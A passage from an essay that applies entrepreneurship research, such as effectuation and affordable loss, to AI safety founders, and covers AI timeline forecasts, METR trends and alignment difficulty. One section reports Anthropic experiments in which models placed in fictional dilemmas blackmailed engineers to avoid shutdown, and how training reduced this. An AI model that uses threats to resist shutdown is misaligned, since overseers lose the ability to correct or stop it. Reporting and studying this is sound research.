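Research assistants then followed the founders until December 2021, by which time 89 of the 308 had given up their ideas. *Design- and Theory-Based Approaches to Strategic Decisions* (Gambardella and Messinese, 2025) is a later analysis of the same trial and calls effectuation "design-based". *Unleashing the value of a "scientific approach" to entrepreneurship* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Teodorovicz, 2026) lists the main figures from that analysis. The table compares each trained group with the control group.

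| | Scientific group | Effectual group |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving up the idea (2022 thesis) | 3.3 percentage points higher | 4.8 points lower |
| Share giving up the idea (2025 version) | 6.4 points higher | 5.3 points lower |
| Total revenue per start-up (2022 thesis) | €3,673 higher | €159 lower (not significant) |

Learning effectuation also made founders give up later, but it didn't raise their earnings, at least in the first year or so, while the scientific group quit more and earned more.

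The evidence for these differences is weaker than the thesis's p-values suggest. In a group of about 100, a gap of 4.8 points is five start-ups. If the training had no effect, two groups of this size would differ by six points or more about a third of the time. They would differ by at least 9.2 points, the gap the thesis gives between the effectual and scientific groups, about one time in seven. The thesis reports much smaller p-values because it calculates the margin of error from differences between the instructors' classes. Each comparison has only about eight classes, and with so few, this method tends to understate the error.

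The revenue result depends on a few companies. Most of the start-ups earned nothing, and the most successful earned €124,000. Three start-ups earning that much would account for the scientific group's whole lead.

Effectuation may also have been taught poorly. The research team wrote the lessons for both methods, and Messinese's supervisors, Alfonso Gambardella and Arnaldo Camuffo, are leading advocates of the scientific approach. The effectual group was taught to keep exploring despite bad news, so their persistence may partly reflect that instruction. But in Sarasvathy's version, repeated refusals are useful because they may mean that the product has to change. The lockdowns also put the effectual group at a disadvantage, because effectuation depends on winning people over, which is harder when founders can't meet them.

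*Different Approaches to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making* (AEA RCT Registry, 2020), the plan filed before the study, describes a planned sample of 500 start-ups in four groups, including one with no training. The results cover only the three trained groups, so they can't show whether learning effectuation is better than receiving no training.

### When persistence makes sense

Messinese's mathematical model explains why effectual founders might be right to carry on after bad news. Let p be the chance that an idea succeeds, s the gain if it does and L the loss if it fails. Going ahead is worthwhile when ps > (1 − p)L, which is the same as

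p > L / (s + L)

Suppose success would bring €100,000. A founder who would lose €50,000 by failing should go ahead only if the chance of success is above about 33%. A founder who has capped the loss at €10,000 should go ahead if it is above about 9%. If disappointing interviews lower both founders' estimates from 40% to 20%, the first should stop and the second should continue.

This assumes that the cheaper attempt could win the same prize, which is often untrue. It also measures the loss only in money. For a founder who can afford to lose €10,000 but has only two years to be useful, the months may be the larger loss, so L has to include them too.

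The 2025 paper's findings are more favourable to effectuation than the thesis's. Gambardella and Messinese report that effectuation produced more breakthroughs, although the scientific approach gave higher average performance among the start-ups that survived. *The Two Opposing Strategies for Decision-Making in Uncertain Conditions*, Costa's summary of the paper for Bocconi, reports that effectual founders whose start-ups were based on patents had average revenues above €17,000. They were also 45% more likely than scientific founders to commit to their ideas. However, effectuation also led to more false positives, meaning bad ideas that founders went ahead with.

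The result for patents would matter to AI safety founders, whose work is often technically new. But it comes from a subgroup of an already small trial, and patents are not among the eleven characteristics that the researchers' plan listed for such comparisons. Researchers who compare enough subgroups will usually find one in which the method that did worse overall did better.

### Testing the scientific approach by itself

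Researchers have tested the scientific approach on many more founders than they have effectuation. The first trial, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020), gave 116 Italian start-ups ten sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. Half also learned to predict how their idea would perform and to test those predictions rigorously, while the others followed their intuition. Those trained in the scientific approach earned more and were more likely to pivot.

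They describe effectuation, along with trial and error, as one of the ordinary shortcuts that founders use. In the trial, the scientific approach beat general training plus intuition. The trial didn't compare it with effectuation, because nobody had taught the control group to limit their losses or seek commitments. The same is true of the larger trials that followed.

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined the original trial with three new ones, in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in total. The control groups again learned similar material without the scientific method for using it. Founders taught the scientific method were 9.8 percentage points more likely to give up their idea, and they earned about €7,000 more in revenue on average. For comparison, about 34% of all the firms gave up, according to Innovation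 Growth Lab's summary of an earlier version of the paper, and average revenue was €15,538.

The training also changed how often founders made radical pivots, which the researchers define as changes to what the business offers or whom it serves. It made founders 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 points more likely to pivot twice. It reduced both the share who never pivoted and the share who pivoted three or more times.

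Camuffo and his co-authors offer two explanations. One is efficient search, in which a founder with a theory knows what kind of solution to look for and so doesn't have to try everything. The other is methodic doubt, in which a founder who has had to write down why an idea should work also notices ways it might not, and demands better evidence before going ahead. They worked out both explanations after seeing the results, so the trials don't independently confirm them.

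Giving up more often is an improvement only if founders give up the right ideas. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, studied this in 382 of the founders. Those who had learned the scientific approach judged the value of their projects more accurately and, before stopping, lowered their expectations sooner. They also came up with more new ideas and launched a higher proportion of their projects. This is the best evidence in these trials that the extra quitting reflected good judgement and not just discouragement.

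The London trial is less encouraging for someone with a new idea. In *Making business model decisions like scientists*, Novelli and Spina (2024) found that scientific training had no overall effect on revenue among the trial's 261 entrepreneurs. Training helped founders who thought their business model was largely settled, but founders who were still working out the basics did worse with it. Drawing on interviews, they argue that the settled founders used the method to refine their business model, while trained founders still working out the basics began to question the whole business and put off acting, unlike untrained founders at the same stage, who took whatever opportunities came up.

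That fits Sarasvathy's claim that effectual logic is most useful early on, but does not test the claim. The control founders received the usual tools and could combine them as they wished. They may have improvised, but nobody taught them effectual logic. The study also followed founders for only nine months, and the benefits of rethinking a weak business may take longer to appear.

Some of these papers study the same founders, so the total number of founders is smaller than it appears. The replication's 759 founders are the 116 from the first trial, the 382 from the study of project selection and the 261 from London. Camuffo and his co-authors concede in their 2026 paper that much of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers, including themselves, and say they would like others to join in.

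### Does the theory add anything to the testing?

The scientific approach combines a theory with a set of tests, and either might explain its effects. Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2025) separated the two in a trial with 151 agricultural entrepreneurs in Tanzania, reported in *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* Two groups each had six half-day sessions over about three months. One learned to test the assumptions in their business quickly, as in the "lean startup" method. The other learned to develop a theory first and then test it.

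Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary entrepreneur in Dar es Salaam who notices that city households spend 20% to 30% of their income on charcoal, and wants to sell them cooking gas. Using the lean method, she fills in a canvas and tests each part one at a time. She might interview at least ten likely customers and learn that families want to cook faster and clean up less. With a theory, she would first set out how the parts of the business depend on one another. For instance, if families would switch to gas to save time, a cheap cylinder they had to queue for would remove their reason to switch.

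The two groups gave up their projects at similar rates, but the founders with a theory made more money. In the 2026 summary by Camuffo and his co-authors, these founders' profits were $1,494 higher (p = 0.008) and their revenues $1,548 higher (p = 0.148), so the revenue difference could easily be chance. Founders with a theory were also more likely to change the core of the business and its daily operations together, which suggests that they understood how the two were connected, although this result is statistically weaker.

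Camuffo, Gambardella and Jannace (2025), in *Causal Reasoning and Performance*, made a similar comparison in eight trials with 1,556 start-ups in eight countries. Founders who learned to use both theory and evidence had 1.7 times the sales growth of those who learned only to gather evidence, and of a control group. Learning to experiment without a theory had no significant short-term benefit. Similarly, in Smolka and colleagues' survey, experimentation was linked to performance only among founders who also planned.

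The lean method is a more demanding comparison than intuition, but it isn't effectuation either. Sarasvathy points out in *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments* that lean founders test hypotheses about a market that already exists instead of seeking commitments from people who will help to make one. The entrepreneur in Dar es Salaam could test a hypothesis by interviewing ten families about gas, or seek a commitment by asking a block of flats to pay in advance for the first twenty stoves.

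Critics of the scientific approach say it helps little with surprises that nobody could have included in a theory. Camuffo and his co-authors answer in their 2026 paper that founders can rebuild a theory when events contradict it. They also grant that effectuation may work better when goals, partners and the market are all changing at once. Apart from the patent result, no trial has shown this advantage.

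### Stopping when time is short

The finding about giving up may be the most useful one in these trials for founders who think they have only a few years. If an AI safety founder with three years left spends nine months on a bad idea, they lose a quarter of the time in which any project could matter, whereas a commercial founder would lose nine months of income.

Suppose that one project in five is good, that a good one takes 18 months to complete, and that founders try projects one after another until they find a good one. A slow founder needs nine months to recognise a bad project and a quick founder needs three. If they have three years left, they must start a good project by month 18 to finish it. The slow founder has time for three attempts, starting in months 0, 9 and 18, and the quick founder has time for seven. The chance of completing a good project in n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

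| Time left | Slow founder | Quick founder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% (1 attempt) | 49% (3 attempts) |
| 3 years | 49% (3 attempts) | 79% (7 attempts) |
| 10 years | 93% (12 attempts) | over 99% (35 attempts) |

Stopping quickly adds about 30 percentage points when two or three years remain, but only about 7 when ten years remain.

With three years left, the quick founder loses the advantage if the three-month test wrongly rejects more than about 54% of good projects. Tests that poor are possible in AI safety because feedback is so weak. Founders can still test the earlier steps in a theory of change, such as whether a company will give them access to its models or whether researchers will use their tool. They have good reason to stop if the answer is no, but the project could still be useless if the answer is yes.

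Founders who get better at deciding when to stop may also leave the field. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Lee reports an experiment that tested short, intensive entrepreneurship training with 553 American science and technology start-ups. Trained founders closed their companies sooner and more often, and were then less likely to start another. Their surviving companies raised more money, but that may be partly because the weakest had closed. The closures were a gain only if the founders went on to do something more useful, as an AI safety founder might by closing a weak project to join a stronger one.

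Theorising also takes time. Camuffo and his co-authors (2026) suggest that the scientific approach may work less well under acute time pressure, and the London founders who stopped to rethink their businesses fell behind in the short run. Setting a pass mark takes much less time, and founders can add one to an effectual plan. The two engineers who can spare four months for an audit could decide beforehand to drop it if the company hasn't given them access to its agent by the sixth week. Affordable loss alone would let them continue to the end of the fourth month, about eleven weeks later.

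## How unpredictable are AI timelines and alignment difficulty?

An AI safety founder faces all three kinds of unpredictability that Sarasvathy illustrates with urns. Suppose the two engineers run a company's agent 200 times on one task, and its true rate of leaking a password is 10%. The error in their test is a matter of risk, because they can calculate that the rate they observe will usually fall between 6% and 14%. What the agent will cost to run next year is ordinary uncertainty, because they can estimate it from how prices have moved. What an AI system more capable than every human expert would do with the password is the third kind, because nobody has any past cases from which to estimate it.

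AI timelines and alignment difficulty, the two things a founder would most like to know, don't belong wholly to any one urn.

### When very capable AI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. The institute asked about a commercially available AI system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was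 2047.

These dates don't account for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that chance lowers the probabilities to roughly 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' estimate doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks it will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. His definition requires more ability than the institute's, but it doesn't require the system to be affordable or on sale. The different definitions seem unlikely to explain most of a gap of about 20 years. Timing may explain some of it, because Patel changed his mind in the three months before he wrote, well after the panel had answered.

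Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. Mowshowitz (2026) relays an even more urgent estimate from Christiano, an alignment researcher, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

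| Forecaster | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
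| Kokotajlo | The same | Over 50% |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | One in three |

Much of the disagreement concerns a feedback loop. As Erdil describes it, better AIs would use a fixed stock of computing power more efficiently to do AI research, which would make the AIs better still. The loop might produce ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years.

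Patel's main evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open problems, in 88 hours. He argues that AI research should suit these systems even better than mathematics does, because AI companies mainly care whether a new training recipe works, and they can find out by running it.

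The systems are weaker at work that is harder to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. If choosing a research direction is more like designing an evaluation than proving a theorem, the loop could stall at that step.

METR has also looked for the loop inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of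 the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Founders outside the large companies are therefore uncertain about the loop partly because much of the best evidence is secret.

Forecasters have also changed direction more than once. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), they moved their predicted AGI dates earlier during 2023 and 2024 and mostly later during 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. Someone who keeps drawing balls from an urn will see their estimate of its contents settle, but these forecasts have not settled. This doesn't prove the date is unknowable, since sensible people change their minds when news arrives, but a three-year plan will probably outlast the forecast it is based on.

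### What a founder can forecast for a year

Some narrower quantities have followed trends. METR measures the difficulty of tasks, mostly software tasks, by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. The best public models now have a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers.

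Prices have followed a trend too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on an exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

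Suppose the two engineers want to sell a monitor, an AI model that reads everything a company's agent does and flags anything suspicious. It costs $2 per job to run and customers would pay 50 cents, so the cost has to fall fourfold. At 13-fold a year, that would take six to seven months. The cost may fall more slowly, because Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance drops 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even at 4.7-fold, the engineers would wait less than 11 months. They can start building now without knowing which rate applies or when very capable AI will arrive.

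They could not plan ten years ahead in this way. The rates of 13-fold and 4.7-fold give costs that differ by a factor of 2.8 after one year and about 26,000 after ten.

Even the one-year forecast covers only part of the business. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to AI's market cost. A reader of their article argued that the cost of finished work will fall more slowly because it also includes retries and paying a person to approve the result. The engineers, for example, would have to pay somebody to review whatever the monitor flags.

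METR's trend has also changed speed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration came from a new mix of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but in November it was still about tenfold a year. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and applies three of these rates.

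| Doubling time | Until models do half of 100-hour tasks | Until models do half of 2,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 13 months | 43 months |
| 3.6 months | 7 months | 22 months |
| 89 days | 6 months | 18 months |

At any of these rates, a group that designs tests around 100-hour tasks should expect to replace them within about a year to keep up with AI progress. AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working year by some point between spring 2028 and summer 2030, depending on the rate. Engineers who start a three-year research programme now would finish in time only at the slowest rate.

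The speed of the trend is better established than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

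Ordinary work may also be much harder for AI than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Closing a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current rate, and Naam reports that the gap is growing. The gap matters little to someone designing tests with checkable answers, but a great deal to a founder who is counting on AI to do most of a researcher's job by a certain date.

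Short-term forecasts also go wrong, but people find out sooner. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts "much too conservative". The March estimate had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, which was a good reason not to abandon the January forecast quickly. November's figure of 27 hours is close to that forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

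### How hard alignment might be

Nobody has a comparable graph for alignment difficulty. But researchers can train a model to behave well in one setting and test whether it behaves better in another. This matters because developers can't train a model on every situation it will be used in.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments at Anthropic. In the company's earlier research, some models placed in fictional dilemmas had blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues first trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

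The researchers then tried examples in which a person faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. These examples were much less like the test, but they matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment. In another experiment, documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

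Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, hardly ever resorted to blackmail. But it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. A developer who checked only the blackmail test would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Kutasov and colleagues call several of their results surprising. The results are encouraging for alignment, but they also suggest that alignment is hard to forecast, because even the people training the model didn't know which lessons would carry over.

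Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can go through identical alignment training and still adopt different values, depending on which documents developers trained them on beforehand.

This makes it hard to say what any research agenda is worth. Suppose one agenda improves alignment training, and is worth 50 units if that training carries over to far more capable systems and 5 if it doesn't. A second agenda builds tests to reveal when training has failed to carry over, and is worth 30 units either way. If the chance of carrying over is 20%, the first agenda is worth 14 units (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5), less than the second. If the chance is 80%, it is worth 41, more than the second. Present evidence doesn't rule out either probability. More experiments on today's models could narrow the range, but researchers can't test systems that don't exist yet.

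### The plan of 2024

Much of the AI safety field has worked from a plan that depended on guesses about both timelines and alignment. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a researcher's series of April posts on the online forum LessWrong, describes the plan as it stood in mid-2024. AI companies would gain time by promising to stop if their models became too dangerous. Developers would build AI good enough to double or triple researchers' output, and rough methods would be enough to keep it in line. That AI would then help people find lasting technical and political solutions. The field put the least effort into this last step, and many people hoped to "wing it".

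The second post, also titled *Have we already lost?*, goes through what went wrong:

- The promises look unlikely to hold. Most other companies adopted weaker versions of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic later loosened its own.
- AI progress has been fast enough that the author can't rule out almost complete automation of coding by 2028, which leaves less time than the plan needed.
- Ambitious research agendas, including the effort to reverse-engineer what happens inside models, have not paid off in a big way.
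- The US government came to oppose AI safety explicitly, and cooperation between countries became harder.
- Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so a mistake by one company could do more damage.

On the positive side, the author thinks rough, practical alignment methods have worked a fair bit better than expected, and that governments outside the United States are more likely to have influence. Readers disputed parts of the account. One said the plan it describes was that of one circle within AI safety, and another called it an exaggeration to say that the field no longer exists independently of Anthropic.

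Some of these failures were foreseeable. A planner in 2024 could have estimated the probability of a change of government, and could have guessed that competing companies would loosen their own rules. The planner would have been much less likely to think that the US government might designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, as it later did.

Better forecasts might have helped the plan, so its record doesn't show that founders should give up forecasting. Nor is the record clear support for effectuation, because the step that failed most clearly relied on other people's promises. The companies had committed little that they would lose by changing their minds, whereas a self-selecting partner in effectuation commits real resources.

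### Acting on broad probabilities

Forecasters can reply that a wide range of possible dates is still useful. According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between 20% and more than 50% is not huge, and that a sensible plan is needed either way. People insure their houses against fires they think very unlikely, without knowing what year a fire would happen.

The same reasoning applies to the two engineers' choice between a three-year research programme and a four-month audit. With the values they assigned earlier, the programme was the better choice if the chance that three years remain was above 30%. Suppose the decisive system is AI more competent than any human expert. On Erdil's figures, the chance that three years remain is between 80% and 90%, so the programme is worth 80 to 90 units, compared with 30 for the audit. Most of the expert panel would presumably put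 the chance higher still. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's view should also choose the programme, unless they think there is more than a 70% chance that such a system arrives within three years. Patel's forecast may put the chance that three years remain above or below 30%. Even so, people whose forecasts differ by decades can often agree on what to do next.

However, the calculation is weaker than it looks, because the programme's 100 units depend on alignment difficulty, which is harder to forecast than a date, and on the assumption that the engineers have listed the outcomes that matter. The engineers' estimate of the time left could also change before the programme ends, as Patel's did within three months. Repeating the calculation every few months helps only if they have planned the work so that it produces useful results even if they stop partway.

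Broad probabilities can also show when a forecast hardly matters. If the engineers have no idea whether alignment training will still work on far more capable systems, they might put the chance at 50%. The training agenda is then worth 27.5 units and the testing agenda 30. A firm offer of staff and access to models for the training agenda could easily outweigh such a small gap.

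## Whose losses have to be affordable?

When the two engineers checked whether they could afford a four-month audit, they counted only their own money and time, which is how affordable loss normally works. *Affordable Loss* (Dew, Sarasvathy and colleagues, 2009) explains that everyone who joins a venture judges separately what they can afford to lose. If the audited company lends the engineers a colleague one day a week, its head of security decides whether the company can spare that day. Because participants set limits only on their own losses, nobody sets one for the people who never joined.

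### Limited liability and consent

In ordinary business this is mostly good enough. If a restaurant company fails, the owner loses the savings she put into it, the bank loses part of its loan and the landlord loses some rent. Limited liability means the owner does not have to pay the company's debts beyond what she invested. The bank and the landlord knew this when they signed, and they could have charged more, asked for a personal guarantee or refused.

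A pedestrian hit by the restaurant's delivery van never chose to deal with the restaurant. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, would keep limited liability against creditors who chose to deal with a company, but doubt that it should apply to people the company injures. They point out that a dangerous company can be profitable for its owner even if it does society more harm than good, because the owner doesn't pay for all of the harm. Owners therefore spend too little on precautions, and too many companies enter dangerous industries.

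Affordable loss may make this worse. Dew and colleagues expect founders who use it to start more ventures, including some with a negative expected value, and they advise founders to keep cash spending as close to zero as possible. But money that founders keep out of a venture isn't available to compensate anyone the venture injures. LoPucki (2026) notes in *Against Limited Liability* that no generally applicable law requires a company to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance. He lists AI among the technologies that could make the resulting losses much larger. If the engineers set up a company with $30,000 and have spent it by the time a hospital sues, the hospital may get nothing from the company.

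### Cleo's objection and Kidd's reply

In November 2025, a commenter called Cleo raised a broader objection under Kidd's post *AI Safety Undervalues Founders*. Cleo argued that investors favour founders who take big risks because an investor can't lose more than the investment. An investor who puts $1 million into each of 20 start-ups is $30 million ahead if 19 fail and one returns $50 million.

AI safety projects have no such floor, because they can do unlimited harm as well as unlimited good. Suppose a funder backs 20 of them. Eighteen achieve nothing, one does 50 units of good and one does 50 units of harm. The good and harm cancel out, and taking bigger risks would only increase both. Cleo concluded that AI safety founders should be risk-averse. Cleo also mentioned the unilateralist's curse, which is that when many people could each launch a risky project, the one who goes ahead is likely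 to be someone who underestimates the harm.

Cleo's argument removes a reason to seek risk, but it does not by itself give founders a reason to avoid it. A risk-neutral founder would subtract the expected harm from the expected good. Extra caution makes sense if nobody could undo the harm, or if founders tend to underestimate it.

A founder can be careful with their own savings while exposing other people to serious harm. Expert entrepreneurs see themselves as cautious, and one told Sarasvathy, "Never take any risk if you can help it," but he was talking about covering his own costs.

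Kidd replied that he and Cleo probably disagreed about how much harm most AI safety start-ups could do. He thinks it is relatively hard for one to do significant harm, especially enough to outweigh its expected benefits, because people across the economy are working so hard to make AI more capable. His exceptions were a new frontier AI company, perhaps the size of France's Mistral, and a toxic advocacy group. He said Mechanize and Calaveras, two start-ups that sell material for training AI models, might also be exceptions.

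His reply works best for harm from speeding up AI, where a small group's contribution is tiny compared with the industry's. It works less well when people rely on one particular group. If a hospital trusts an AI agent because of a single audit, a mistake in that audit is just as harmful however much the rest of the industry does.

In the comments, Kidd also said he knew of only those two start-ups of their kind that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. To cancel out the good the 150 do, each of the two would have to do 75 times as much harm as the average organisation does good. That seems unlikely, but the comparison depends on which companies he counts. Another commenter suggested that the central examples of AI safety founders are the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. If those companies belong in the count, they could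 easily outweigh all the others, whether their effect is good or bad.

### How a small group could harm outsiders

The same commenter feared that young founders would end up selling reinforcement learning environments to big AI companies. Developers train their models on these environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. A founder might build one to teach agents not to leak passwords, then find that customers want it because it also makes agents better at office work. The commenter guessed, but was not confident, that such products mostly make things worse, and offered to bet that many more of these start-ups would appear within a year or two.

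Safety companies can also speed up AI by doing what they promise. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares them to cybersecurity firms, which help the internet economy grow by making its systems trustworthy, and argues that AI's acceleration will stall unless somebody reduces the risks. A founder who thinks AI is already moving too fast would have to count this speed-up as a harm.

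Alignment methods may also help the wrong people. A method that makes a model follow its developer's wishes more reliably would also work for a developer who wants to censor, which is the danger named in the title of *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026). The paper does not call for ending alignment research. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats whether alignment work will increase misuse as an open empirical question, and recommends that technical papers include a short assessment of the danger. Founders could write such an assessment before they start.

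The main danger of the engineers' audit is false assurance. Suppose they run the agent 200 times and see no leaks. If its true leak rate were 1.5%, they would still get this result about one time in 20 (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The company advertises the result, which persuades a hospital to let the agent handle patient records. At 10,000 jobs a month, a 1.5% leak rate would mean about 150 leaks a month. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do. A benchmark score of 99.9% is therefore less informative than the 0.1% of cases in which the system failed.

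*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside assessments of leading AI systems vary substantially in access and rigour and are usually done under confidential contracts. An audit can also go out of date, because companies frequently update their systems without giving assessors access to check them again.

A policy group can do damage without making a technical mistake. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht argues that politicians now have much less need for neutral experts to explain AI, so the influence of advice depends more on alliances and political capital. AI safety groups partly share both, so if one group misleads a senator's staff, the next may not get a meeting.

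A campaign can also provoke a backlash. The Washington Examiner opinion article *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (2026) accuses Anthropic's policy network of begging for government intervention out of self-interest and of damaging America's position in AI. The article is weak evidence that the campaigning did any harm, but it shows that some people resent it.

### A second cap

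Suppose that the audit, besides being worth 30 units, has a 2% chance of costing outsiders 2,000 units because hospitals trust an agent they shouldn't. Its expected value falls from 30 to

30 − 0.02 × 2,000 = −10

The engineers still risk only $30,000 and four months, so the audit still passes the affordable loss rule. But it is worth doing only if the chance of disaster is below 1.5%.

One remedy would be a second cap, on third-party loss, meaning harm to people who did not agree to bear it. This is an extension of the rule and not part of effectuation as Sarasvathy and her colleagues present it. As before, L(x) is the founders' own worst loss and A is the most they can afford. Let H be the harm to outsiders, q the chance of causing it, and T the most expected harm the founders allow themselves to impose. They would go ahead only if

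L(x) ≤ A and q × H ≤ T

If the engineers set T at 30 units, which is what the audit is worth, the audit fails because its expected harm is 40 units. At this level, the second cap is the same as an ordinary expected-value calculation. Founders who share Cleo's caution could set T at 10 units, which would require the chance of disaster to be no more than 0.5%.

The cap has to include q because somebody can imagine a disastrous result of almost any AI safety project, so a limit on the worst conceivable harm would rule out nearly all of them. But q and H are the kind of forecast that affordable loss is supposed to make unnecessary. The engineers can look up their savings, but not the chance that a hospital they have never heard of will rely on their report.

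Setting T is difficult too. Martina (2019) divides affordable loss into what founders are able to lose and what they are willing to lose. The engineers might be able to estimate how large a loss a hospital could survive, but only its patients can say what they are willing to risk, and nobody has asked them.

Past experience would narrow the range only a little. Suppose none of Kidd's 150 organisations had ever caused a disaster. If each had faced a 1.5% chance of causing one, there would still have been about a 10% chance that none of them would (0.985¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.10). Some harm may also take years to appear.

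Founders could pay someone else to make the forecast. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* discusses a similar problem in proposed markets where investors back a charitable project early and sell their share of the credit if it succeeds. Their share is worth nothing whether the project does no good or does terrible harm, so they may back projects that everyone expects to be harmful on balance.

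Readers of that post suggested making each project put up money that it would forfeit if it turned out harmful, or buy insurance against the harm. If every insurer quoted the engineers a very high price, the engineers would have good reason to reconsider the audit. But insurers would have to estimate q and H before the work began. Another reader doubted that markets could price rare catastrophes that no market participant had experienced.

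### Reducing the harm instead of predicting it

An effectual founder could reply that reducing the chance of harm is better than estimating it. The engineers could begin with a copy of the agent that holds only fake passwords and show the results only to the head of security. They could also ask for a contract that forbids the company from advertising the audit. If these steps cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5%, the audit's expected value rises from −10 to 20. The engineers still need to believe that the precautions bring the chance comfortably below 1.5%, but they don't need an exact figure.

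Small steps like these help when early mistakes do little harm and the founders can see them. They help much less when the first step is irreversible. If the engineers publish a new way of making agents reveal passwords, anyone can copy it the same day.

Stopping early protects the founders more reliably than it protects other people. Hansmann and Kraakman observe that firms often close long before their victims can sue, and that state law commonly holds shareholders responsible for only three to five years after a company dissolves. If the engineers run out of money and shut down, their report may stay online while the company keeps changing the agent. They could reduce this danger by putting an expiry date on it.

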